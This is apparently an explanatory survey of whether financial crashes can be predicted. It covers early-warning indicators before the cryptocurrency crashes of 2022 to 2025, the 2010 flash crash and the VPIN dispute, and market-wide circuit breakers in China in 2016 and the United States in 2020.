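| May 2022, collapse of the Luna token | 67 | 38 | 56 | no data | no data |
| November 2022, failure of the FTX exchange | 67 | 54 | 82 | no data | 26 |
| August 2024, unwinding of yen-funded trades | 72 | 8 | 10 | 44 | 3 |
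| December 2024, wave of forced selling | 79 | 26 | 51 | 49 | 13 |
| February 2025, first tariff announcement | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| April 2025, "Liberation Day" tariffs | 85 | 21 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| October 2025, record cascade | 10 | 59 | 54 | 41 | 74 |

The price column comes closest to being high for all seven crashes, with a rise in most settings before five of them but in almost none before the other two, which both followed sudden tariff news. Garcia Seuma suggests that the five developed over hours or days as traders reacted to an insolvency, a funding problem or an expected policy date, which left time for recovery to slow. The two tariff shocks changed prices within minutes.

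Seven crashes are too few to establish two types, and the April 2025 crash blurs the division because it was also a tariff crash but had the strongest price signal of the seven. Garcia Seuma treats the division as a hypothesis to test on future crashes.

Variance was not a useful warning sign. Before the October 2025 crash, it rose in 34 of the 39 settings for price and in most settings for open interest and the two positioning ratios, and it behaved much the same before the other crashes. But it also rises in ordinary periods, because volatile hours in these markets tend to cluster together.

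The October crash also shows how a single case can mislead. Autocorrelation rose in 29 settings for the taker ratio and 23 for open interest, but in only 4 for price. When Garcia Seuma ran the same analysis on August 2024, it rose in 28 settings for price, 3 for open interest and 1 for the taker ratio. He calls the October pattern "clean, mechanistically plausible, and wrong". It was plausible because borrowing and forced selling drive a cascade, so signs of strain might well appear in them before they appear in the price.

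The price result in the other five crashes may be weaker than it looks. In August 2024, the median *τ* for price was only 0.05, close to no trend. One to three days of minute-by-minute data contain thousands of overlapping readings, so even a very faint trend can pass a standard significance test. Garcia Seuma also dated every crash except October 2025 to the end of its steepest hour, so the run-up data include part of the plunge. Boettiger and Hastings found with their simulated populations that a final plunge can by itself raise autocorrelation.

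### A real pattern that makes a poor alarm

The variance of the taker ratio fell before all six crashes with the necessary data, whereas the theory of slow recovery predicts a rise. Garcia Seuma reads the fall as a sign that impatient traders had become persistently one-sided, but falling variance alone shows only that the balance between buying and selling had become steadier.

To check whether this also happens in normal times, he picked 300 ordinary moments from the same data, excluding any followed within a day by a price drop of more than 4%, and treated each as if a crash had started there. The variance fell before 49% of these moments. If each real crash had the same 49% chance, the probability of the variance falling before all six would be 0.49⁶, or about 1.4%. The falls were also unusually steep, and a test that accounts for their size puts the probability of a coincidence at about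 5 in a million. That figure is approximate because the ordinary moments came from the same few months as the crashes and are not fully independent.

That small probability applies to the six crashes as a group. Individually, four of the six had a steeper fall than 95% of the ordinary moments. An alarm set at that level would have caught those four, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A trader who checked once a day for the roughly 1,070 days between November 2022 and October 2025 could have expected around 53 false alarms and four real ones, so about 7% of the alarms would have been right.

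### How far the October cascade fed itself

Binance no longer publishes individual liquidations, so the seven-crash study had to infer them from open interest and trading. Hyperliquid, another exchange, records every position and forced sale on a public ledger. A companion paper a week later, *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026), used that ledger to measure how much each forced sale in October 2025 led to others.

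The quantity he wanted was the branching ratio, the average amount of new forced selling that one dollar of forced selling causes:

*branching ratio = price fall per forced dollar × forced dollars per unit of price fall*

If the ratio is below 1, each round of selling is smaller than the last and the chain dies out, leaving total selling at 1/(1 − ratio) times the initial amount. If the ratio is 1 or above, the chain can keep growing until no positions are left to close. In the first half hour, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size forced another $19.5 million of sales. The ratio was therefore about 0.2, so $100 million of initial selling would lead to roughly $125 million in total.

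The ratio peaked there, up from 0.03 the day before and 0.10 in the three hours before the cascade, and later fell back to 0.03. After the cascade began, a fund run by the exchange absorbed 63% of the forced sales, so they never reached the open market. In the worst minute it absorbed $576 million out of $641 million. The first 30 minutes accounted for 88% of the selling.

Garcia Seuma concludes that the cascade was more like one large sweep through positions already close to their limits than a long chain reaction. In a second calculation, $644 million of the eventual $733 million in forced sales reached the market in the first half hour, leaving a ratio of later sales to total sales of 0.12. This supports his conclusion less than it appears to, because the calculation counts the whole first half hour as the initial shock, although liquidations can follow one another much faster than that.

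The larger gap is that the measurement covers only one exchange. Traders buy on one exchange and sell on another whenever prices differ, so a forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower the price on Binance and trigger liquidations there, which then lower the price on Hyperliquid further. Nobody has measured the ratio for the whole market, which could be higher.

The ratio rose from 0.03 to 0.10 before the cascade, but it did not reliably distinguish the seven crashes from similar price declines that did not end in a cascade. Garcia Seuma estimated the ratio for all seven, using substitutes where he lacked direct data, and only four were above the median for those declines. A higher ratio did not predict a larger cascade, and neither did the amount of borrowing or how easily trades moved the price.

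### Tests on a century of stock prices

Stock markets offer a much longer record. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, analysed daily values of the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They ended each series at the year's highest price, more than a month before the crash, so the data excluded the plunge. Autocorrelation showed little or no trend, while variance rose strongly before every crash. Two other American indices and two European ones gave broadly similar results.

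They then searched 115 years of the Dow for similarly strong trends, with a *τ* above 0.9, and found 16. Nine came before a crash or a smaller crisis, and seven were false alarms. Counting nine as warnings is generous, because one of them ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash in October 1929. The signals came anywhere from a few months to about five years ahead, which is too wide a range to help anyone decide when to sell.

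Guttal and colleagues propose that the shocks grew stronger. In the formulas for slow recovery, larger shocks raise variance but don't change autocorrelation, which matches their results. A large enough shock can tip a market that is still far from any tipping point.

In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) also found little slowing but did not confirm the rise in variance. They studied Black Monday in 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the crisis of 2008, using 200 and 500 trading days of data before each. A simple test made nearly every trend look significant, including many in the wrong direction, so they shuffled the daily price changes to create artificial histories and checked how often a trend as strong as the real one arose by chance.

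After that correction, only one convincing result was left, a rise in autocorrelation before Black Monday, which had a 4.5% probability of arising by chance. It appeared with 200 days of data but not with 500. Even this result may be luck, because six data series, two record lengths and three indicators make 36 tests, and at the usual 5% level one or two of them should succeed by chance.

Diks and colleagues attribute the disagreement over variance partly to different crises and settings. Guttal and colleagues calculated each value from 500 days of prices, which Diks and colleagues considered too long to detect trends that develop over a few months. Nayar and Islam (2024), in *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions*, later tested individual American shares, and their results fell between those of the two earlier studies. They found no trend in autocorrelation and a weak rise in volatility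 before 20% falls.

The stock-market results seem to conflict with the five cryptocurrency crashes in which price autocorrelation rose, partly because the studies used different standards of proof. Guttal and colleagues required a *τ* above 0.9 for a strong trend, whereas the seven-crash study counted any rise that passed a simple significance test, the kind that at first misled Diks and colleagues. The studies also use different timescales, and a market's recovery could slow at the scale of minutes without any trace in daily prices.

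### Weak indicators or a different kind of crash

One explanation for these results is that markets approach tipping points but the indicators are too crude to detect the approach. A single price series shows only a small part of a system with many exchanges and borrowers. Traders also respond to warnings, as Diks and colleagues point out, and may set off the crash early by selling. If this explanation is right, better data could eventually produce a usable alarm.

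The other explanation is that these crashes are not critical transitions, so there is no slowing to detect. Garcia Seuma looked for evidence in the pairwise correlations between 22 to 30 cryptocurrencies. Near a critical point, the differences between these correlations should grow sharply. In six of the seven crashes, the correlations instead jumped at the start, and in five the differences between them shrank. Such a jump fits a sudden shock to a heavily indebted market better than a gradual loss of stability.

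The second explanation has more support, especially for the sudden tariff shocks. It fits the daily stock-market data and explains why prices gave no warning before the biggest cascade on record. It does not explain the rising autocorrelation before the other five crashes, unless that signal disappears under a stricter test. Garcia Seuma acknowledges that correlation is only one way to measure how connected a market is.

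If he is right, a monitor should measure how much forced selling a given price fall would set off, as with the ten funds, instead of waiting for recovery to slow. Total borrowing is too blunt a measure, because $100 billion of positions is far more dangerous when most of the triggers for forced sales lie just below the current price. Garcia Seuma considers a map of those triggers the most promising untested indicator. Hyperliquid's record of forced sales would help him build one, but it begins in May 2025 and covers only the last of the seven crashes.

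## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The steepest part of the fall lasted less than five minutes and ended with an automatic five-second pause in trading. By comparison, the October 2025 cryptocurrency cascade took 25 minutes to reach its worst minute. Researchers still dispute whether a live measure of one-sided trading gave warning before the 2010 crash.

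### From one sell order to shares at a penny

The staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, on 30 September 2010. It begins with E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 index of large American companies that trade on an electronic market CME Group runs from Chicago. All times are New York time.

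Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

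High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms avoid holding large positions, so at about 2:41 they began to sell what they had accumulated, often to one another. Passing the same contracts around raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Its sales target would be 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 changed hands, and 9,000 after a minute in which 100,000 did. The price fell by about 3% from 2:41 to the end of 2:44.

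Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Waiting buy orders had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. It reached its low at 2:45:28, when the exchange's automatic pause began. Trading resumed five seconds later at 1,056.75 index points, and within three minutes the price was back at 1,097.

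The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The size of the order therefore cannot explain the crash by itself. The number of buyers present also mattered, and trading volume had not indicated it. The CFTC and SEC staff concluded that heavy trading is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large order.

The crash did not require any firm to malfunction. According to *The Flash Crash*, a study of the day's trading, high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the previous three days, keeping small holdings and trading in high volume. In *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), CME's chief executive told regulators that the company's review had found no apparently mistaken trades in its markets. A supervisor watching for one misbehaving firm would probably have seen nothing unusual.

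Individual shares had a separate crisis, much of it after the futures had begun to recover. Many automated traders stopped quoting prices when the swings exceeded their limits. Some orders to trade at any available price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers at prices such as one cent or $100,000 that nobody expected to use. The CFTC and SEC staff counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:00, most shares were trading near their earlier prices.

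Donohue blames part of this disorder on inconsistent rules across exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too quickly, but other exchanges kept trading them normally, so orders went to exchanges with fewer buyers. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, and the shares reached one cent elsewhere at 2:47:54. Procter & Gamble also reached its low after the exchange had slowed trading in its shares. But by Donohue's timings, the manufacturer 3M reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in its shares, so rerouted orders cannot explain that fall.

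The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have stopped trading. Regulators later introduced price bands for individual shares and tighter market-wide halts.

### How the five-second pause worked

CME's Stop Logic guards against stop orders setting each other off in a chain. A stop order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a chosen level, or to buy if it rises to one. Traders use stop orders to limit losses, but one order can trigger the next, as with the selling rules of the ten funds in the opening example.

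Donohue describes such a chain in the last second before the pause. The E-mini was trading just under 1,070 points when several sellers took it down to 1,062. That triggered a stop order for 150 contracts, which pushed the price to 1,060.25. More stop orders were triggered and took it to 1,059. Another stop order for 150 contracts then pushed it to 1,056, where there were more stop orders. The last six points of the fall took about five milliseconds.

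Stop Logic pauses order matching when triggered stop orders would trade at prices beyond a set limit, before those trades can trigger more stop orders. For the E-mini, the limit was six points, about half a percent of the index, and the pause lasted five seconds in regular hours and ten outside them. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but could not submit new market orders. This gave buyers time to return while the waiting stop orders could not push the price down further.

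The timing supports Donohue's view that the pause stopped the fall. The market reopened slightly above its low and rose, even though the fund was still selling. But CME had an interest in praising its own system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause. The share price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began to rise at almost the same moment, although trading in its shares had not paused. Buyers may have been returning anyway, or traders in the tracking fund's shares may have been following the futures, as they often do.

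In its response to the joint report, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. These pauses do not depend on anyone foreseeing the fund's order or knowing why buyers have left, but someone still has to anticipate that stop orders can trigger one another and choose the limit in advance.

### VPIN, a measure of one-sided trading

Such a pause starts only after a fall is under way. In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012) proposed a measure that they believed could warn of trouble earlier, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading (VPIN).

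Market makers are firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day and earn a small margin on each trade. They lose money when they trade with people who know more about where the price is going. If most orders come from one side, market makers may suspect this is happening and stop trading, which makes a crash more likely. Easley and colleagues call such orders "toxic".

In the underlying model, let *α* be the chance that new information arrives in a period, *μ* the rate of orders from informed traders when it does, and *ε* the rate of orders from uninformed buyers, with the same rate for uninformed sellers. The expected share of informed orders is

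*αμ / (αμ + 2ε)*

Informed traders can't be identified directly, but uninformed buying and selling roughly cancel, so the gap between total buying and total selling approximates *αμ*. Total volume corresponds to *αμ + 2ε*. VPIN is the gap divided by total volume.

Easley and colleagues calculate VPIN by dividing the trading record into buckets of equal volume instead of equal time. Each bucket holds one fiftieth of an average day's volume, so VPIN updates about 50 times on a normal day. On 6 May 2010, VPIN updated 137 times because trading was so heavy.

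The next step is to estimate how much of each bucket was buying and how much was selling. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so the question is which of them was pressing to trade. The "bulk" method infers this from price changes over one-minute intervals:

*share of buying = Z(price change / usual size of price changes)*

*Z* is the cumulative normal distribution, and the usual size is the standard deviation of one-minute price changes. With no price change, the method counts half the volume as buying. A fall of one standard deviation gives 16% buying, and a fall of two gives about 2%. VPIN then averages the imbalance over the last *n* buckets, each of volume *V*:

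*VPIN = sum of |sell volume − buy volume| / (n × V)*

Take three buckets of 1,000 contracts each:

| Bucket | Trading | Estimated buying | Estimated selling | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 contracts in a minute when the price fell by one standard deviation, then 400 with no change | 295 | 705 | 410 |
| 2 | 1,000 contracts with no price change | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 contracts in a minute when the price fell by two standard deviations | 23 | 977 | 954 |

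VPIN is (410 + 0 + 954) / 3,000, or about 0.45. The result would be the same if the price had risen by these amounts, because the formula ignores the direction of the imbalance.

### Was VPIN unusually high before the crash?

In a 2011 paper, Easley and his co-authors wrote that VPIN had reached its highest level in the history of the E-mini by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. In a 2012 paper, they reported an extreme reading at least two hours before the crash.

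Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated the measure from a complete record of E-mini trades and could not reproduce the record high. They found a value of about 0.53 at 2:30, a level VPIN had exceeded on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month. The later bulk version had exceeded its own 2:30 level on 49 earlier days. VPIN did reach a record on 6 May, but only after 3:00, when the crash was over.

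The result also depends slightly on where the first bucket begins. Andersen and Bondarenko tried 400 starting points and got readings between 0.52 and 0.56 at 2:30, none of which was a record.

These findings contradict the 2011 claim but are largely compatible with the 2012 one. Easley and colleagues call a reading extreme when it is higher than 90% of all readings, so one reading in ten is extreme by definition. They ranked readings against data from 2008 to 2011, which included more than a year after the crash. This hindsight may matter little, because they found that the distributions before and after the crash were almost the same. The larger problem is that VPIN is so often this high without a crash following.

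An alarm set at the 2:30 level would have sounded on 27 days up to and including the crash, only one of which had a flash crash. Some of the others fell during the 2008 financial crisis, when a market maker might have found the alarms useful. But a supervisor looking for a sudden collapse would have had little reason to treat 6 May differently from the other 26 days.

Easley and colleagues also tested VPIN on ordinary price swings. In 84% of cases where the E-mini moved by more than 0.75% within one bucket, VPIN had been in the top quarter of its readings just beforehand. But VPIN is in its top quarter 25% of the time by definition, so the false-alarm rate at this threshold is close to 25%. They acknowledge that most high readings do not precede a large move in the next bucket, but argue that market makers leave only when VPIN stays high for a while.

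They also give examples from other markets. Crude oil lost over 8% on 5 May 2011 after VPIN passed its 90% mark at 9:53 a.m. In June 2011, natural gas fell 8.1% within seconds and then recovered, but VPIN had been low beforehand. Traders blamed a typing error or a faulty program. The oil example alone is weak evidence, for the reason Boettiger and Hastings give about famous disasters.

### Does VPIN add anything to volume and volatility?

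Andersen and Bondarenko's deeper objection is that VPIN can rise simply because trading speeds up. The original version used a "tick rule", which labels all the volume in a minute as buying or selling according to the direction of the last price change. When trading is slow, a bucket contains many minutes and buying minutes can cancel selling ones, but when trading is fast enough for a single minute to fill the bucket, the imbalance is automatically 100%.

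They show this with one fixed series of trades that fills a bucket in six minutes and has an imbalance of zero. When the same trades arrive twice as fast, the imbalance rises to 0.4. It is zero again at triple speed, 0.6 at four times the speed and 1 at six times, which shows how erratic the measure can be.

The effect persists even if every minute's direction is a coin toss. With one minute in a bucket, the imbalance is always 1. With two equally busy minutes, the directions match half the time (imbalance 1) and differ half the time (imbalance 0), so the average is 0.5. With ten, the average is about 0.25. From 2:40 to 2:55 on 6 May, buckets filled in less than a minute, so the original VPIN had to rise sharply whether or not selling outweighed buying.

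Easley and colleagues replaced the tick rule with the bulk method, which can divide even a single minute's volume equally between buying and selling. They argue that the expected imbalance does not change when trading volume is scaled up, provided that the imbalance is spread evenly within each bucket. This condition does not seem to hold in their own data. When they shortened the intervals so that the average bucket contained 30 of them instead of one, the average imbalance fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

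The bulk method also brings in recent volatility, because larger price changes produce larger estimated imbalances. Volatile periods tend to continue, so a measure that contains current volatility will help to predict future volatility even if it says nothing about informed traders. Andersen and Bondarenko therefore compared VPIN with simpler predictors. The table shows the percentage of the variation in the size of later price moves that each one explained:

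| Predictor | Next bucket | Next 50 buckets, about one average day |
|---|---|---|
| Original VPIN | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| Number of minutes per bucket, with random trade directions | 7.6 | 27.2 |
| Trading volume over the past day | 8.9 | 33.6 |
| Bulk VPIN | 11.1 | 39.3 |
| VIX, expected volatility implied by option prices | 21.3 | 78.4 |

The second row shows the most damaging result for the original VPIN. A version with no information about who was buying or selling predicted volatility about three times as well. The bulk version did better than volume, but the VIX, which was already available live, explained about twice as much. When Andersen and Bondarenko removed the effect of speed by using blocks of equal volume instead of minutes, the measure tended to be lower in volatile markets.

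In their rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) reject the conclusion that VPIN essentially does not work. They say their critics attacked a method they do not advocate and conclusions they did not draw, and that independent research supports the measure. They had earlier argued that only a reading's rank matters, because its absolute level depends on choices such as the bucket size. Andersen and Bondarenko point out that ranking does not change the order of the readings, so the 26 or 49 earlier days with higher values still rank higher.

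Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, conclude that VPIN does not improve volatility forecasts that already account for current volume and volatility. Their case is stronger because it explains why VPIN correlates with later price swings, as both sides find, without implying that it gives useful warning of them. Easley and colleagues had applied for a patent on VPIN, which gave them a financial interest in it but does not affect the calculations.

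The simpler live signals were not much clearer. The VIX, trading volume and waiting buy orders all showed strain before 2:32, but Andersen and Bondarenko found that neither volume nor the VIX clearly indicated an imminent jump in volatility. One promising exception was a version of the imbalance that kept its direction, so buying in one bucket could offset selling in another. It showed selling pressure growing sharply just after 2:00, half an hour before the large order. Andersen and Bondarenko noticed this in hindsight and did not test how often it happens on ordinary days.

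### How much of the warning anyone could have used

If VPIN had been a reliable alarm and had signalled at 2:30, as first claimed, a supervisor would have had 11 minutes before the steep fall began and about 15 before it ended. At that time of day a bucket took up to three minutes to fill, so waiting for a second reading to confirm the signal would have taken until about 2:33. If the supervisor had then taken ten minutes to decide, it would have been 2:43, with the steep fall already under way and about two and a half minutes left before the low. The British nuclear rule of about 30 minutes would have ruled out relying on a person to respond in that time.

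Two hours' notice would have been enough to consult exchanges and market makers, but not to decide what to do. The large sell order did not start until 2:32 p.m., so at lunchtime there was no order to stop. The supervisor would have had to restrict trading for hours on a signal that appeared about once a month or more often, and such disruptive precautions would usually have been unnecessary.

An automatic rule could have made full use of even the 2:30 signal, but its response would have had to be mild enough to repeat often. Easley and colleagues suggest that an exchange could slow orders on the side causing the pressure and speed up those on the other side, which might keep market makers in business. They left this for future research.

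Stop Logic needed no advance warning, because the same system measured the danger and acted on it. Its false alarms also did little harm. It paused trading 77 times across CME's products in 2010, including eight times in equity futures. Even if every pause had lasted the maximum of 20 seconds, the total would have been less than 26 minutes for the year. When precautions disrupt trading this little, a sensitive setting makes sense even if few of the pauses turn out to be necessary.

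But the pause came only at the last step of the fall. The E-mini had already lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, mostly through sales that did not set off a chain of stop orders fast enough to trigger a pause. The pause also covered only the futures, so more than two minutes later Accenture shares could still trade at one cent.

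## Trading halts in China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

CME's Stop Logic paused one futures market for five seconds in 2010. Other circuit breakers stop an entire stock market for 15 minutes or for the rest of the day, which gives people, and not only computers, time to respond. Their record is mixed. They stopped American share trading four times in March 2020, and it restarted without serious trouble, but China withdrew its circuit breaker in January 2016 after four days.

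### What circuit breakers measure

American exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day the previous October. The current version dates from 2012 and follows the S&P 500 index. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, explains how it works. A computer compares the index with its previous closing level once a second. A fall of 7% stops all trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13%. Each of these halts can occur only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

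Price bands apply to single shares and move with the price. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the American system, which regulators introduced after the 2010 flash crash. Each band is centred on roughly the share's average price over the past five minutes. Large, heavily traded shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below that average for most of the day, and the limit for most others is 10%. If the best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes.

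A band catches sudden moves but can miss large, gradual ones. If a big company's share slides from $100 to $80 at a steady $1 a minute, its five-minute average is never more than about $2.50 above the current price, so the share can lose a fifth of its value without triggering a pause. The market-wide rule can miss sudden moves, because no fall smaller than 7% triggers it, however fast.

Many European exchanges use volatility auctions. If the next trade would take place too far from a reference price, the exchange suspends normal trading in that share, collects orders for a few minutes, and then matches as many as possible at a single price.

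| Circuit breaker | What it measures | How fast it acts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| American market-wide halt | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Within about a second | 15 minutes without trading at 7% and 13%, closure at 20% |
| American price band | Distance of one share from its recent average price | Blocks trades outside the band at once, pauses after 15 seconds | At least 5 minutes without trading |
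| European volatility auction | Distance of the next trade from a reference price | Before the trade takes place | An auction, usually lasting a few minutes |

All three rely on coincident indicators, because they measure a price move that is already under way.

### Four days of the Chinese rule

China's circuit breaker took effect on Monday 4 January 2016. It was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A rise or fall of 5% in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day.

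On the first day, the index was down 5% at 13:12, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). Trading resumed at 13:27, but the loss reached 7% and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January, HKEX's first notice recorded the 5% fall at 09:42. Trading resumed at 09:57, and the market closed at 09:58, according to a second HKEX notice. Investors could trade for only about 14 minutes that day, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016).

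That night the Chinese regulator suspended the rule, effective the next day (Mondo Visione, *China Securities Regulatory Commission Suspends Circuit Breaker*, 2016). The regulator admitted that the rule had amplified the market's swings, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

The thresholds were low for such a volatile market. BOFIT notes that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer. By comparison, the MWCB Working Group counted 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 fell 7% or more below its previous close.

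The thresholds were also close together, a mistake American exchanges had already made. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for 30 minutes at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow Jones was down about 4.5%. After trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The initial 4.5% fall was not exceptional, as the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the SEC (1998) staff who reviewed the episode wanted much higher thresholds. Many in the industry thought the short distance between the two thresholds might have added to the selling.

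### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may sell while they still can, and their sales can trigger it. This is called the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory that a halt can increase price swings by leading people to trade sooner.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a fuller model in which investors trade with one another to share risk. Suppose an investor holds $100 of shares and borrowed $90 to buy them. A 10% fall would wipe out the investor's own money, but in an open market the investor can sell some shares after each small drop. This isn't possible when the market is closed, so the investor has to reduce the debt before the closure. The buyers are more cautious investors, who will take the shares only at a lower price. The price falls towards the threshold, which gives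 other borrowers a reason to sell.

In the model, volatility and trading increase sharply near the threshold, and returns become more skewed towards large falls. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) conclude that the mere presence of a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the triggering price.

The effect is hard to measure because a market near a threshold will often reach it anyway. For a price that moves at random with no trend, the chance of touching a threshold before the close is approximately

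*2 × Z(−distance to the threshold / usual size of moves in the rest of the day)*

where *Z* is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the index has just reached the first threshold and the usual size of moves in the rest of the day is 3 percentage points. With a gap of 2 points, as in China, the chance of reaching the second threshold is about 50%. With a gap of 6 points, as in the United States, it is about 5%. If a rush to sell increased the usual size of moves to 4 points, the Chinese figure would rise to about 62%. In this example, the narrow gap does more damage than the magnet effect.

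The narrow gap between the two thresholds does not explain the speed of the second closure. At the same level of volatility, a typical one-minute move would be about 0.2 percentage points, but on 7 January the index fell roughly 2 points in about a minute. Fear of the 7% closure could explain this, but so could sell orders that had built up during the pause. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers both days, but the rule did not last long enough to halt trading on any others.

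One possible remedy is to base halts on the level of volatility instead of a fixed price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which this change weakens the magnet effect.

### Four halts in March 2020

The American circuit breaker stopped trading four times in eight trading days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The table uses the MWCB Working Group's figures, and the percentages are changes in the S&P 500 from the previous close:

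| Date | Trading stopped | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

S&P 500 futures had already hit their 5% overnight limit before the first three halts, so a halt soon after the 9:30 opening was no surprise. Before each halt, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators. More than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options then stopped trading on schedule.

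The futures market was slower to halt because CME did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff waited for the announcement on the call and stopped trading manually about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The delay mattered little on those mornings, but a minute would have been a long time during the 2010 flash crash.

All the shares in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Quoted prices became steadier, and the combined volume of the opening and reopening auctions was similar to that of normal openings in January. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, three of the four halts came soon after the opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so prices might have become steadier on those days even without a halt.

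*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, comparing the change around a halt with the change in a comparison group. It finds higher volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices immediately after trading resumed. It also finds more trading and more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest, and concludes that the halts helped on balance.

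Evidence on the magnet effect is divided. The MWCB Working Group saw no sign of it at 7% or 13%. On 11 March, the index fell 6.1% and then turned back, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold without reaching it. The group also argued that the index had not been drawn to 7% in particular, since it kept falling after the halts. That argument is weak, because traders can rush to sell before a halt and still have reason to sell after it.

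According to an abstract in John Lothian News, a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The federation, whose members have an interest in the rule, presents the results as support for it in a press release titled *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Chen and colleagues, however, report that their own data analysis supports their model's predictions.

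Four halts are too few to show whether the thresholds act as magnets, especially since three of them came within six minutes of the opening. The index approached 7% gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. The length of a halt may explain part of the difference from China. A 15-minute pause gives an indebted investor little reason to panic, whereas China's 7% threshold locked investors in until the next day. The closest American equivalent is the 20% threshold, which the market has never reached. The MWCB Working Group draws no conclusion about whether the 20% threshold would act as a magnet.

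### How halts interfered with one another on 24 August 2015

Price bands had their first test in a market-wide fall on 24 August 2015, after a night of heavy selling in Asia. In the NYSE report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 1,278 pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of these, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of investments and list their own shares on an exchange.

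Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the price falls below that value, they buy the fund and sell the shares it holds. That morning many NYSE shares opened late and others were paused, so market makers could neither be sure what a fund was worth nor sell its holdings to protect themselves. Many bought less or withdrew. Fund prices then dropped far enough to pause trading in the funds too, and options on a paused fund also stopped trading.

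The effect varied even between nearly identical funds. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compared three funds that track the S&P 500. Two stayed fairly close to the futures price, but the third had extreme price swings and two trading pauses. Between those pauses, its bid-ask spread was more than 250 times the normal level. Trading in another fund paused 11 times that day.

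The bands also slowed the recovery. At the time, they were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. A large company's stock that opened at $100 could fall to $91 without a pause. After 9:45, when the band narrowed to 5%, a quick rebound to $100 would trigger a pause because the upper limit was about $95.50. Wilson and colleagues found that more than 60% of the pauses followed rising prices, and that 50 occurred at 9:45 itself.

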